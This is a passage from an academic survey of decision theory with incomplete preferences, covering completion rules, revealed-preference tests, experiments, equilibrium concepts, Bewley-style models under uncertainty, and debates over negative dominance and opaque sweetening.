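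This cautious rule is attractive because she gives up a sure result only when she could defend the decision to anyone. However, a single pessimistic distribution can determine her choice. Gilboa and colleagues concede that the rule is extreme if the set contains every distribution compatible with the hard evidence. They suggest taking the worst case over a smaller set, or choosing one distribution from it, though they recognise that choosing a single distribution might seem too arbitrary. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) applies the same kind of caution to a different incomplete ranking, and finds that it gives the completion most averse to unknown probabilities.

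When the gaps come from several utility functions, the cautious rule has a more basic problem. It would value each job at the lower of its two scores, so the result would depend on the units used for each score.

| Units for both functions | A | B | C | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 50 | 50 | 62 | C |
| W = 0 and A+ = 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.69 | A |
| W = 0 and B = 1 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.78 | B |

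All three rows represent the same preferences. The rule makes sense only with a common measure, such as the single utility function of Gilboa and colleagues or the sure amounts of money in the model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues. The five jobs have no such measure. Even with one, the rule can rank an option equal to a strictly better one. On the original scores, for example, it ranks a job scoring 90 and 50 no higher than A.

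Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, lets the completion depend on the stakes. Someone who has seen fifteen draws from an urn, nine of them black, may accept a small bet on black but have no settled preference about a bet a hundred thousand times larger, because she is not confident enough in her belief for stakes that high. If she must decide anyway, she can use only the beliefs that are firm enough for the stakes, like a government that bases its climate policy on scientific certainties, or she can use all her beliefs, like an entrepreneur who acts on a gut feeling. The first policy may ignore relevant but less established expert opinion, and the second lets weakly supported beliefs determine high-stakes decisions.

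A completion need not be transitive. Nishimura and Ok pair a sure ranking, which may be incomplete, with a complete record of what the person picks from each pair of options, which may contain cycles. They discard every option that is not maximal in the sure ranking. From the rest, they keep the smallest group whose members are all picked over every option outside it. Suppose jobs A, B and C remain. If she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, the group contains all three. If she picks A over both of the others, it contains only A.

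Nishimura and Ok also require the pairwise choices to be consistent with the sure ranking. If A+ is surely better than A, and she is willing to pick A over B, she must be willing to pick A+ over B. This rules out the odd pattern that maximality allowed, in which she takes A over B but insists on B over A+. The theory can accommodate much observed behaviour, but it doesn't help someone who does not yet know what she would pick from each pair.

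Other completions start from a particular option. Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences*, use value functions that need only be accurate in comparisons with a chosen reference point. The simplest assigns 0 to the reference point and anything equally good, 1 to anything better, and −1 to everything else. With C as the reference point, C gets 0 while A and B get −1, so C comes first. An option is maximal exactly when it comes first under the function built around it. This works on any menu, without convexity or common units. But it treats incomparable options as worse than the reference point, so A, B and C each come first when used as the reference point. The method can find every maximal option, or describe someone who keeps what she has unless something is clearly better, but it gives her no reason to start from one job instead of another.

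### Telling gaps from ties by watching choices

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, argue that choices can reveal incomplete preferences and distinguish them from indifference, although economists often assume that choices always reveal a complete ranking. The standard theory relies on the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that if someone is willing to choose A from a menu that includes B, then whenever she is willing to choose B from another menu that includes A, she is willing to choose A from it too.

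The person with the five jobs violates this axiom. She is willing to take either A or B when they are the only options, but when A+ is added, she is willing to take A+ or B but not A. If A and B were tied, she would then take only A+, so her willingness to take B shows a gap, as in the small-improvement test. Eliaz and Ok replace the axiom with a weaker one. Suppose y is on a menu and, for every option x that a person is willing to choose from it, there is some menu containing x from which she is willing to choose y. Then she must be willing to choose y from the original menu too. The person with the five jobs satisfies this axiom. It does not require her to be willing to choose A from the menu of A, A+ and B, because she never takes A when A+ is available.

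Some incomparable pairs cannot be distinguished from ties using a given set of choices. Among the five jobs, B and C are incomparable with each other, both are better than W, and both are incomparable with A and A+. Someone indifferent between B and C would make the same choices from every menu of these jobs. Eliaz and Ok exclude such pairs by a regularity condition on preferences. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that the condition does not reduce the range of choices the theory can explain, since we can treat each such pair as a tie. To show that B and C are not tied, we need another option, such as a job scoring 63 and 63, which is better than C but not better than B.

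### Experiments

A single choice does not show what else the person was willing to choose. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) therefore let 138 laboratory subjects select as many options as they liked from each of 50 menus. The options were six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20, and each menu contained two, three or four of these pairs. At the end, the computer drew one menu for each subject. Subjects who had selected everything on that menu received one of its options at random. The others made a final choice from it, and lost some of their cash payment if they took something they had not selected earlier. Someone who is indifferent between the options loses nothing by selecting them all, while someone with a strict preference risks getting a worse one.

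Subjects selected both options on 16% of the two-option menus, and took longer on average to do so than to select one (7.6 seconds against 5.8). Gerasimou measured each subject's consistency by the smallest number of decisions that must be discarded for a single complete ranking, with ties allowed, to explain the rest. This number averaged about 11 out of 50, and was at least 25 for every one of 10,000 simulated subjects who chose at random. It was at most 15 for 100 of the 138 subjects, and 83% of the rankings recovered from those 100 contained at least one tie.

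Ties seem to be common, so not every sign of hesitation should be treated as a gap. The subjects may still have had gaps, however, because the design counts selecting both options as indifference, and a subject who could not compare two pairs of gift cards might also have selected both.

Charging subjects to postpone a choice separates indifference from a gap in preferences more directly. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment in which subjects faced 75 decisions between lotteries and could postpone any of them. One decision was drawn at random for payment, and subjects who had postponed it then had to choose and lost 0.50 pounds or euros. An indifferent subject has no reason to risk the fee, since either lottery would do. An earlier design by Danan and Ziegelmeyer left a week between the postponement and the choice, during which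 subjects might learn something relevant. The newer experiment has no such delay, so paying to postpone is better evidence of a gap, though a little more thought might close it.

Forcing people to choose may also create some of the inconsistency that experimenters observe. According to *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), Nielsen and Rigotti found that many of their subjects had incomplete preferences, and that the subjects chose less consistently when they were forced to choose. This fits the theory, since someone who must choose between incomparable options can easily produce a cycle. But incomplete preferences may not fully explain the inconsistency. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports data in which violations of completeness and transitivity appear together. Theories based on sets of utility functions keep transitivity, while theories based on regret keep completeness. The paper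 notes that nobody has yet developed or tested a model that drops both but keeps independence.

### Equilibrium in games

In a game, each player's menu consists of the outcomes she can reach given the others' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is normally a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others. With incomplete preferences a player may have no best response, so equilibrium requires only that each player's strategy be maximal, meaning that she cannot reach an outcome she strictly prefers by changing only her own strategy.

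Sophie Bade proved in 2005 that these equilibria are exactly the ones we get by completing the players' preferences in every possible way. In an equilibrium, no player prefers an outcome she could reach by changing only her own strategy, so some completion of her preferences ranks the equilibrium outcome at least as high as every outcome she could reach that way. Conversely, a completion keeps every strict preference, so any profitable change of strategy remains profitable.

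Weighted averages are easier to work with than completions, which are hard to list. In 1959, Lloyd Shapley studied games in which each payoff is a list of numbers. He assigned weights to the numbers for each player, solved the resulting ordinary game, and varied the weights. As Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues explain, this method finds all the equilibria if the players can use mixed strategies, which choose between actions at random. Evren proves a similar result for players whose preferences meet his conditions. Mixed strategies make each player's menu convex, so every maximal response is best under some utility function or weighted average.

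Allowing mixed strategies can also destroy equilibria. In a game with one player and the menu A, B and C, choosing C is an equilibrium only if she cannot toss a coin between A and B. Evren calls an equilibrium randomisation-proof if no player can improve on her action by randomising, and shows that the weighting method finds exactly the unmixed equilibria with this property. Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues find the other unmixed equilibria by using value functions built around each candidate. They apply the method to two competing firms whose owners want profit and whose managers want revenue, and find an equilibrium that no weighting of the two aims would produce.

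Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen (2015), in *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences*, doubt that equilibrium is the right concept for such games. If a player cannot compare her equilibrium strategy with some alternative, she has no clear reason not to switch. They instead propose rationalisable strategies, the strategies players might adopt if all are rational and all know it. Each player believes only that her rivals' strategies lie in some set. She rejects a strategy if another gives an outcome she prefers, whichever strategies in that set her rivals play. In a finite game, the rationalisable strategies are those that remain after repeatedly rejecting strategies in this way until no more can be rejected.

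Another example with two firms shows how much the concepts differ. The market price is 2 minus total output, and each unit costs 1 to produce. Each firm wants profit, and it also wants sales as long as it makes no loss. If the rival produces s, a firm's profit peaks at an output of (1 − s)/2 and falls to zero at 1 − s. Between these quantities, more output means higher sales but lower profit, so every quantity in the range is a maximal response. The equilibria therefore fill a triangle with corners at the output pairs (1/3, 1/3), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

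Any output from 0 to 1 is rationalisable for either firm. Both firms may produce 1, each expecting the other to produce nothing, although the price then falls to zero and both make a loss. If we learn that each firm values a unit of profit at least as much as two units of sales, the rationalisable range narrows to between 1/6 and 2/3. As the weight on profit grows without limit, the range shrinks towards 1/3, the usual answer for firms that care only about profit.

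Kokkala and colleagues prove that adding preferences never creates a new rationalisable strategy, so an analyst who uses only the preferences she is sure of will not wrongly exclude any strategy. This is useful but does not favour rationalisability over equilibrium, because if no player gains by switching under the fuller preferences, none gains under the original ones. A better argument for rationalisability is that a player who cannot compare two responses has no reason to stay with one of them. The same is true of a player who is indifferent between two responses, so the argument has some force even with complete preferences, but incomparable responses can be much more common than tied ones. A further claim, that players who cannot rank all outcomes cannot reasonably have preferences over lotteries, goes too far, because such players may rank some lotteries and not others.

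Rationalisability also lacks the link to completions that Bade proved for equilibrium. In an example by Kokkala and colleagues, one player chooses top, middle or bottom, and the other chooses left or right. The first player ranks top-right above top-left above bottom-left, and middle-left above middle-right above bottom-right, with no comparisons between the two chains. The second player has no preferences, so the first must allow for either move. Bottom is then rationalisable, because top is better than bottom only against left, middle is better only against right, and the other comparisons are unranked.

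Yet bottom is not rationalisable under any completion. If the completed ranking puts middle-left above bottom-left, middle is better than bottom against both moves. If it does not, the two chains join into one, with top-right above everything and bottom-right below everything, so top is better than bottom against both moves. The analyst can therefore rule bottom out if the first player has complete preferences that the analyst simply doesn't know, but if the player's preferences themselves have gaps, she may still reasonably play bottom.

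## When the probabilities are unsettled as well

Unlike lotteries, most real choices do not come with given probabilities. Someone considering a job at a new company may have no settled view of the chance that the company survives, so gaps in her preferences can come from her beliefs as well as her values.

The standard setting for such choices comes from Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann (1963). It has finitely many states of the world, exactly one of which is true, and an act assigns a lottery to each state. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, give the example of an act that yields $10 or $20 with equal chances if the Republicans win the next presidential election, and otherwise a 25% chance of $5 and a 75% chance of $10. There are agreed odds for the lotteries but not for the election. An ordinary lottery is a constant act, which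 gives the same lottery in every state. We mix acts state by state, so independence and continuity apply to them as they do to lotteries.

Suppose p(s) is the probability of state s, and f(s) is the lottery that act f gives in that state. The expected utility of f under p and u is then

V(f; p, u) = Σ p(s) E_{f(s)}[u],

with the sum running over the states. A preference relation over acts can leave p open, u open, or both.

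### One utility function, many probabilities

In 1986 Truman Bewley proposed a model in which a person has one utility function u and a closed convex set P of probability distributions:

f ≿ g if and only if V(f; p, u) ≥ V(g; p, u) for every p in P.

Economists also call this Knightian uncertainty. The objective relation of Gilboa and colleagues has the same form.

The model's distinctive assumption is that preferences over constant acts are complete. The person can rank any two lotteries, and her preferences can be incomplete only where an act's lottery depends on the state. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then gives a utility function u, which turns each act into a list of utilities, one for each state. If we also assume that an act is at least as good as another whenever its lottery is at least as good in every state, the improvements form a convex cone that contains every list of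 non-negative changes in utility. The separating hyperplanes therefore have non-negative weights on the states. Rescaled to add up to 1, these weights are the probability distributions in P.

Suppose she cares only about u1 and puts the probability of an event E between 0.4 and 0.6. Acts f and g both give B if E does not occur. If E occurs, f gives A+ and g gives A. The expected score of f ranges from 66 to 74, and that of g from 62 to 68. Bewley's model ranks f above g because, at every probability in the range, f's expected score is higher by 10 points times the probability of E. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) studies a stricter rule, which compares the lowest expected score of one act with the highest of the other. That rule leaves f and g unranked because f's lowest score, 66, is below g's highest, 68, even though f is at least as good in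 every state. The rule may describe people who don't think through the states one by one, but it is hard to defend as a standard for people who do.

Under the set P, a distribution is either fully admissible or irrelevant. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) discusses variational Bewley preferences, which allow degrees in between. But such a relation is transitive only if it is an ordinary Bewley preference, so allowing degrees adds no new quasipreferences.

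### One probability distribution, many utility functions

The reverse case has one distribution p and a set U of utility functions:

f ≿ g if and only if V(f; p, u) ≥ V(g; p, u) for every u in U.

*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) gives axioms for this model and calls its incompleteness "indecisiveness in tastes", as opposed to the "indecisiveness in beliefs" of Bewley's model.

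Here every act is exactly as good as the lottery we get by first drawing the state according to p. For example, if E has probability 0.5, the act f is exactly as good as an even chance of A+ or B. Conversely, if a fixed p converts every act into an equally good lottery, then ranking acts is the same as ranking lotteries, and U follows from the theorem for given probabilities.

Ok and colleagues also show that, given independence and continuity, a partial form of completeness holds exactly when a relation fits at least one of these two models. A person who violates this partial completeness has both unsettled beliefs and unsettled tastes.

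### Sets of probability–utility pairs

To allow for both, we can use a set Φ of pairs, each consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function:

f ≿ g if and only if V(f; p, u) ≥ V(g; p, u) for every pair (p, u) in Φ.

In the simplest version, Φ pairs every distribution in a set P with every function in a set U. The table gives the expected scores of the act f, which yields A+ if E occurs and B otherwise.

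| Probability of E | Under u1 | Under u2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58 | 76 |
| 0.4 | 66 | 72 |
| 0.6 | 74 | 68 |

Job C scores 62 under both u1 and u2. If the probability of E is between 0.4 and 0.6, f is better than C under every pair of a probability and a utility function. As with extreme utility functions, checking the two ends of the range is enough. If the probability may be as low as 0.2, f scores 58 under u1 and 76 under u2, one below C's score and one above it, so f and C are incomparable. The verdict changes at a probability of 0.3, where f and C tie under u1.

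It can also matter which beliefs go with which values. Suppose she consults two advisers and ranks acts only where they agree. One cares about pay, scores jobs by u1 and gives E a probability of 0.6. The other cares about the work, scores jobs by u2 and gives E a probability of 0.2. They value f at 74 and 76, so she prefers it to C. If she instead paired each probability with each set of scores, she would also have to consider 0.2 with u1, and f and C would be incomparable.

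Nau observed in 2006 that the version with separate sets arises naturally when analysts assess probabilities and utilities independently, but that it lacked a compelling axiomatic basis. In *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, Galaabaatar and Karni (2013) gave two axiomatisations of representations with many probabilities and many utilities.

### How utilities come to depend on the state

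Nau shows that, for finitely many states and outcomes, the earlier existence proofs lead to a closed convex set of functions v(s, c), each of which gives the value of a chance of outcome c in state s. A pair (p, u) corresponds to the function p(s)u(c). Most functions v do not split into a probability and a utility in this way, so the proofs do not lead directly to a set of pairs.

Adding the two advisers' functions shows why. Each entry in the next table is the probability of the event times the score of the job, summed over the two advisers.

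| Job | If E occurs | If E does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 72 | 130 |
| B | 46 | 84 | 130 |

The summed function ranks A above B if E occurs and B above A if it does not, although neither adviser's values depend on E. Economists call such a utility state-dependent. The adviser who cares more about pay also thinks E more likely, so the sum gives that adviser's scores extra weight when E occurs. Yet the sum preserves every ranking on which the advisers agree, so a convex set that contains both advisers' functions also contains this one.

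Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, explain the problem in terms of probability. We can treat v, suitably scaled, as a joint distribution over states and prizes. A utility that does not depend on the state then means that states and prizes are statistically independent. Mixing two distributions that each have this property usually creates a correlation between states and prizes.

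Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that, with fixed values, almost no compromise is possible between two people who differ in both their probabilities and their utilities but rank some pair of prizes in the same order. The only probability–utility pairs that respect all their shared strict preferences are their own two. These two isolated points do not form a convex set, so a separating hyperplane cannot be used to find them directly. Seidenfeld and colleagues instead adapt Szpilrajn's method of extending an order, assigning exact utilities to one act after another until the ranking is complete.

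Adding averages to a set of functions never changes the relation the set represents, so state-dependent averages cause no problem by themselves. A problem arises when some gaps in the person's preferences exist only because of a state-dependent function that is not an average of pairs.

### A stronger axiom for fixed values

Anscombe and Aumann excluded state-dependent utilities with an axiom about conditional preferences. Suppose two acts differ only if event E occurs, in which case the first gives lottery q and the second gives lottery r. If an agent ranks the first act at least as high as the second, and definitely gives E positive probability, then she must also rank q at least as high as r when they depend on any other event. With complete preferences, this axiom leaves exactly one probability–utility pair.

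Nau proves that without completeness, the axiom guarantees only that at least one pair agrees with all her rankings, and that pairs determine the highest and lowest expected utility of each constant lottery. The axiom extends preferences between lotteries from one event to another, so it has little effect on someone who has few such preferences.

Nau's example has three states and three outcomes: a best outcome with utility 1, a worst with utility 0, and M in between. The act X gives the worst outcome in state 1, M in state 2 and the best in state 3. The person gives every state a probability of at least 0.1 and ranks X at least as high as an even chance of the best and worst outcomes, which has a utility of 0.5. Two further answers imply that the advantage of X over that even chance is

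- at least p(1) × (0.9 − u(M)), and
- at least p(2) × (u(M) − 0.1).

If M has the same utility in every state, at least one of these amounts is positive, because u(M) must be below 0.9 or above 0.1. The expected utility of X is therefore above 0.5, and Nau calculates that its lowest possible value is about 0.564.

Now let the utility of M be 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2. Both amounts are then zero. With probabilities of 0.41, 0.1 and 0.49 for the three states, X is worth 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.49 = 0.5, and these values fit all her answers. The usual axiom does not exclude them, because no preference her answers imply between lotteries in one event tells us anything new about another. Her preferences therefore don't rank X against, say, a 55% chance of the best outcome, even though every pair that fits her answers ranks X higher.

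Nau's stronger axiom covers exchanges added to another comparison. Suppose f ≿ g, and f remains at least as good when we also exchange one lottery for another in event E. Then f must remain at least as good when we make the same exchange in event F instead, scaled by the lowest probability of E divided by the highest probability of F. The scaling ensures the exchange never counts for more in F than in E. In the example, applying the axiom once raises the lower limit for X from 0.5 to 0.54, and repeating it brings the limit towards 0.564.

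With this axiom, a set of probability–utility pairs represents the whole relation. The axiom excludes no pair that fits the original answers, so anyone who accepts that her values don't depend on the state has no reason to reject it. In practice, an analyst can skip the repeated steps and search directly among the pairs that fit. This search is harder than solving the earlier linear programmes because p(s)u(c) is a product of two unknowns.

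A simpler condition has the same effect when there are finitely many outcomes, including a best and a worst: if every lottery that f might yield is at least as good as the act g, then f is at least as good as g. The advisers' summed function violates this condition. Jobs A and B are each worth 130 for certain, but an act that gives B if E occurs and A if not is worth only 46 + 72 = 118.

One could also keep the usual axiom and change how we reason from it. Nau reports a proposal by Teddy Seidenfeld to add a preference whenever the opposite one would contradict the axioms. In the example, ranking a 55% chance of the best outcome at least as high as X would lead to a contradiction, so the rule adds a preference for X. This gives the limit of 0.564 without a new axiom, but someone who takes gaps in preference seriously might object to treating a ranking she could not consistently reverse as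 one she already holds.

Strict preferences can satisfy the axioms of Seidenfeld and colleagues without agreeing with any pair of a probability and a state-independent utility. In their example with two states, one pair gives state 1 a probability of 0.1 and M a utility of 0.1, while the other gives 0.3 and 0.4. A person has all the strict preferences that both pairs share, and also ranks M strictly above a 10% chance of the best outcome and strictly below a 40% chance. Neither pair fits, because the first ties M with the 10% chance and the second ties it with the 40% chance. Only averages between the two pairs remain, and these give M a different utility in each state. The midpoint, for instance, gives it 0.325 in state 1 and about 0.23 in state 2. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore settle for utilities that are "almost state-independent", meaning that, with high probability, the value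 of a lottery varies between states by no more than a chosen small amount.

### How much comes from beliefs and how much from tastes

We can often find the source of a gap by settling only her beliefs or only her tastes. Suppose again that the probability of E ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. The gap between A and C comes only from tastes, since neither depends on E. She also cannot rank a bet that gives A+ if E occurs and W otherwise against an even lottery over the same two jobs. That gap comes only from beliefs, because it remains whichever score she uses. The gap between f and C depends on both beliefs and tastes. She could close it by learning that E has a probability above 0.3, or by deciding to judge jobs by u2.

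Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, measure the size of such gaps with bets on money. To measure unsettled beliefs about E, they compare a bet on E with lotteries that have the same two prizes and a known chance of winning, and take the width of the range of chances for which she has no strict preference. If the sets of probabilities and utilities are separate, this width equals the highest probability of E minus the lowest, whatever the prizes and her attitudes to risk. To measure unsettled tastes, they compare a lottery with sure amounts of money and take the width of the range she cannot rank against it. Comparing the bet on E with sure amounts gives the overall gap.

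For example, suppose a bet pays $100 if E occurs and nothing otherwise, and she is unsure whether to value money by its amount or by its square root. The table gives the sure amount that is exactly as good as the bet in each case.

| Probability of E | Utility is the amount | Utility is its square root | Gap from tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $20 | $4 | $16 |
| 0.6 | $60 | $36 | $24 |
| Gap from beliefs | $40 | $32 | |

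The overall gap is $56, from $4 to $60. We can divide it into $40 from beliefs and $16 from tastes, or into $32 and $24, depending on which we settle first. Karni and Vierø show in general that the overall measure is not the sum of the measures for beliefs and tastes, because unsettled beliefs also leave open which lottery she must evaluate with her tastes.

Small bets isolate the part of the gap that comes from beliefs. If the bet pays $101 when E occurs and $100 otherwise, both ways of valuing money are nearly linear over that one dollar, and the overall gap is almost exactly 40 cents. As the stakes shrink, the gap per dollar at stake approaches 0.4, the width of the range of probabilities.

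Larger gaps also make people less willing to trade. Bewley suggested that people keep what they have unless an alternative is better under every probability distribution they consider. Karni and Vierø consider a risk-averse investor who follows this rule and holds equal numbers of two securities, one paying $1 if E occurs and the other paying $1 if it does not. If she puts the probability of E between 0.4 and 0.6, she keeps her holdings as long as the first security costs between 2/3 and 3/2 as much as the second. With a settled probability of 0.5, she would keep them only if the prices were equal. Her attitude to risk does not affect this range because she starts with the same wealth whether or not E occurs, but it would if she held unequal numbers of the two securities. *Ever since Ellsberg* suggests using these measures to quantify each subject's gaps in an experiment.

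Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, report evidence of incomplete beliefs. They designed tasks in which certain patterns of choice fit Bewley's model but not models that assume completeness. But incomplete beliefs cannot explain every incomplete preference. In the experiment described earlier, subjects paid to postpone a choice between lotteries with known probabilities, so uncertainty about the odds cannot explain their hesitation.

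All these measures assume that the value of a prize does not depend on the state, and choices alone cannot confirm this. Suppose E is a recession, when a person needs a job more. If she gives a recession a probability of 1/3 but cares twice as much about her job in one, she makes the same choices as someone who gives it a probability of 1/2 and cares equally in both states. Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that, even with complete preferences, we can replace her probabilities with any others that agree about which states are impossible, as long as we adjust the utilities in each state to compensate. This can also change the measured gap in beliefs. If she cares twice as much about the prizes when E occurs, choices that seem to reveal a range of 0.4 to 0.6 come from a range of 0.25 to about 0.43.

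## Whether gambles over incomparable outcomes should be valued by expectation

Ranking lotteries by expected scores puts an even gamble on A+ and B above C. This is hard to accept because the person with the five jobs will end up with either A+ or B, not an average of them, and she prefers neither to C.

### Negative dominance

Lederman calls the principle behind this objection negative dominance: if someone strictly prefers one lottery to another, she strictly prefers some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second.

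According to negative dominance, one lottery is better than another only if some prize of the first is better than some prize of the second. Hardly anyone would dispute this if preferences are complete. When no prize of the first lottery is better than any prize of the second, completeness makes every prize of the second at least as good as every prize of the first, so the first lottery cannot be better. This inference fails without completeness, so negative dominance needs a separate defence. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue that if no prize of the first lottery is preferable to any prize of the second, a chooser can have no reason for choosing the first that defeats her reasons for choosing the second. Rationality therefore cannot require her to choose the first, as it would if the first lottery were better and she knew all the relevant facts.

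Lederman's example is a consumer with no settled rate of exchange between apples and oranges. In the trade (4, −2), she gains four apples and loses two oranges. She prefers neither this trade nor (−2, 4) to (0, 0), which is keeping what she has. An even gamble between the two trades gives her one extra apple and one extra orange on average, and she does prefer (1, 1) to (0, 0). Under negative dominance, however, she may not prefer the gamble to (0, 0), because she prefers neither of its possible outcomes to (0, 0).

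### The conflict with independence

She could simply refuse to value gambles by their average bundles. Lederman's main theorem shows that this is not enough if she accepts independence. Suppose she ranks one bundle at least as high as another exactly when it has at least as much of both fruits. Suppose also that she values a gamble at its average when only one fruit is at stake. Then:

1. An even gamble between gaining and losing four apples is exactly as good as (0, 0). So is the same gamble with oranges.
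2. By independence, equal chances of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) are also exactly as good as (0, 0).
3. Replacing (−4, 0) with (−4, 4) and (0, −4) with (4, −4) improves the lottery, so it is now better than (0, 0).
4. Two of the prizes, (0, 4) and (−4, 4), differ only in apples, so an even gamble between them is exactly as good as (−2, 4). Likewise, an even gamble between (4, 0) and (4, −4) is exactly as good as (4, −2).
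5. By independence again, an even gamble between (−2, 4) and (4, −2) is better than (0, 0).

Negative dominance forbids this preference, and no step in the argument averages apples with oranges. The conflict remains under weaker assumptions. The consumer may accept some exchanges of apples for oranges, as long as she leaves two suitable trades in opposite directions unranked. She may also be averse to risk, or care less about each additional apple, provided that every gamble over one fruit is exactly as good as some sure amount of that fruit.

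Independence and negative dominance do not conflict by themselves. Stochastic dominance, which ranks lotteries only where every order-preserving utility function agrees, satisfies both. But a consumer who relies on it alone has no preference between one apple for certain and a 99% chance of four apples. Lederman proves that if she ranks such gambles by their averages, and a set of utility functions represents her preferences, she must value every gamble at its average bundle.

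### What an average leaves out

Lederman objects that an average loses information about which gains occur together. An even gamble between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) also averages (1, 1). The consumer might prefer this gamble to keeping what she has, because one of its prizes is clearly better, but not prefer the gamble between the two trades.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue the opposite in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, using the example of a job offer. One package pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, and the alternative is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. Someone who values both money and holiday linearly would presumably prefer the first package to the toss, which averages only $150,000 and 30 days. Yet she may not prefer the first package to either package in the toss. Negative dominance rules out this combination of preferences.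 Francis and Gustafsson object that it thereby makes her care about her overall judgments of the outcomes, and not only about the pay and holiday on which she bases those judgments.

The example is persuasive for someone whose preferences have gaps because of considerations she can measure separately. It is less persuasive for someone who thinks holiday is worth little without money to spend on it, because she cannot measure the value of holiday on its own and average it. A person's preferences may also be incomplete because it is indeterminate which of several complete rankings is hers. In that case, the gamble on A+ and B is better than C on every candidate ranking. Tarsney and colleagues agree that rejecting negative dominance is especially natural on this view.

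A slight change to the gamble is also enough to evade negative dominance. Suppose the gamble on A+ and B is changed to include a 0.1% chance of a job scoring 63 and 63. She prefers that job to C, so negative dominance no longer rules out preferring the gamble to C. It would be strange if so small a chance of so small an improvement determined whether she may prefer the gamble. A defender therefore has to leave many similar gambles unranked as well, which requires a principle beyond negative dominance.

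Tarsney and colleagues show that the principle can even count against incompleteness. In one version, a coin toss decides which jobs two friends, Ann and Bob, will do.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann gets A, Bob gets B | Ann gets B, Bob gets A |
| Second | both get A+ | both get B |

Under the first lottery, each friend has an even chance of A or B. Under the second, each has an even chance of A+ or B, so the second is better for both of them. But if the jobs are incomparable for the people who hold them, an outcome in which one friend has A and the other has B is plausibly incomparable with both having A+, and with both having B. Negative dominance then implies that the second lottery is not better overall. Someone who accepts both negative dominance and the principle that a lottery with better prospects for everyone is better has to deny that A and B are incomparable.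 Tarsney and colleagues offer this as an argument for completeness, though they think people committed to incomparability would most naturally reject negative dominance instead.

### Opaque sweetening

A stronger principle compares the prizes state by state. Suppose the person with the five jobs chooses between two acts before a fair coin lands.

| Act | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | B |
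| Second | B | A+ |

The second act is the better lottery, with even chances of A+ and B instead of A and B. But if the coin lands heads, she does not prefer B to A, and if it lands tails, she does not prefer A+ to B. The state-by-state principle therefore does not allow her to prefer the second act, but negative dominance does, because A+ is better than A.

Cases of this kind are known as opaque sweetening, after a puzzle in *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010). In the puzzle, a coin toss decides which of two incomparable items goes in which of two opaque boxes, and one box is sweetened with a dollar. The sealed envelopes discussed earlier have the same structure.

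Hare leans towards what he calls prospectism, which permits an act exactly when it has the highest expected utility under some coherent completion of the agent's preferences. This resembles the rule for menus that permits any option that is best under some utility function. Every completion puts A+ above A, so she must take the second act. Ralf Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also argues for comparing lotteries by stochastic dominance when some outcomes are incomparable.

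On the other side are Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, who hold that she may take either act. Their principle, Competitiveness, permits an act if its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative in every state. (They assume that her choice does not affect which state is actual.)

### Hare's two arguments for the sweetened act

Hare first argues that the dollar counts in favour of the sweetened box and that the chooser knows of nothing that counts in favour of the other. Bales and colleagues reply with a case in which such reasoning fails. After a fire, a charity offers someone one of two boxes. A coin toss decides which box contains a voucher for a suit shop and which contains a voucher for casual clothes. The right box also contains a dollar, and if the coin lands heads, each box contains a suit.

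| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right | suit-shop voucher, suit and $1 | casual voucher and $1 |
| Left | casual voucher and suit | suit-shop voucher |

The recipient would much prefer the casual voucher with a suit to any outcome with the suit-shop voucher, because he could then dress for both work and leisure. Only the left box offers a chance of this combination. But both boxes give the same chance of each voucher and the same chance of a suit, so if we count reasons item by item, the only difference is the dollar in the right box.

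This is a good objection to counting reasons item by item, because the value of a suit depends on what comes with it, but it does not affect the argument from dominance, which compares whole outcomes. The right box does not dominate the left, since it offers no chance of getting the casual voucher with a suit. In the case of the two acts above, each possible outcome of the first can be paired with an equally likely outcome of the second that is the same or better.

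Hare also argues by analogy. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a single box contains item A or item B, and the chooser can take the box with or without an extra dollar. She must obviously take the dollar. These two options have the same possible outcomes, with the same probabilities, as the two boxes in the original puzzle. If only outcomes and their probabilities matter, she must take the sweetened box there too.

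Bales and colleagues answer that taking the dollar is obviously right in the one-box case because it is better in every state, whatever the odds. If a die roll gives item A only a one-in-six chance of being in the box, the agent should still take the dollar. In the two-box case, prospectism would let her take either box after the same change of odds. They regard this as a mismatch between the theory and the intuition meant to support it.

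However, changing the odds has a different effect in the two cases, which explains the mismatch. With one box, it affects both options equally. With two boxes, it makes one likely to contain item A and the other likely to contain item B. She is then choosing mainly between two things she cannot rank, so the verdict ought to change.

### Deferring to a better-informed self

The main argument for allowing either act is that if she knew how the coin had landed, she would not prefer the outcome of the second act, whether it was heads or tails. Since she knows this in advance, it seems that she may take the same attitude now.

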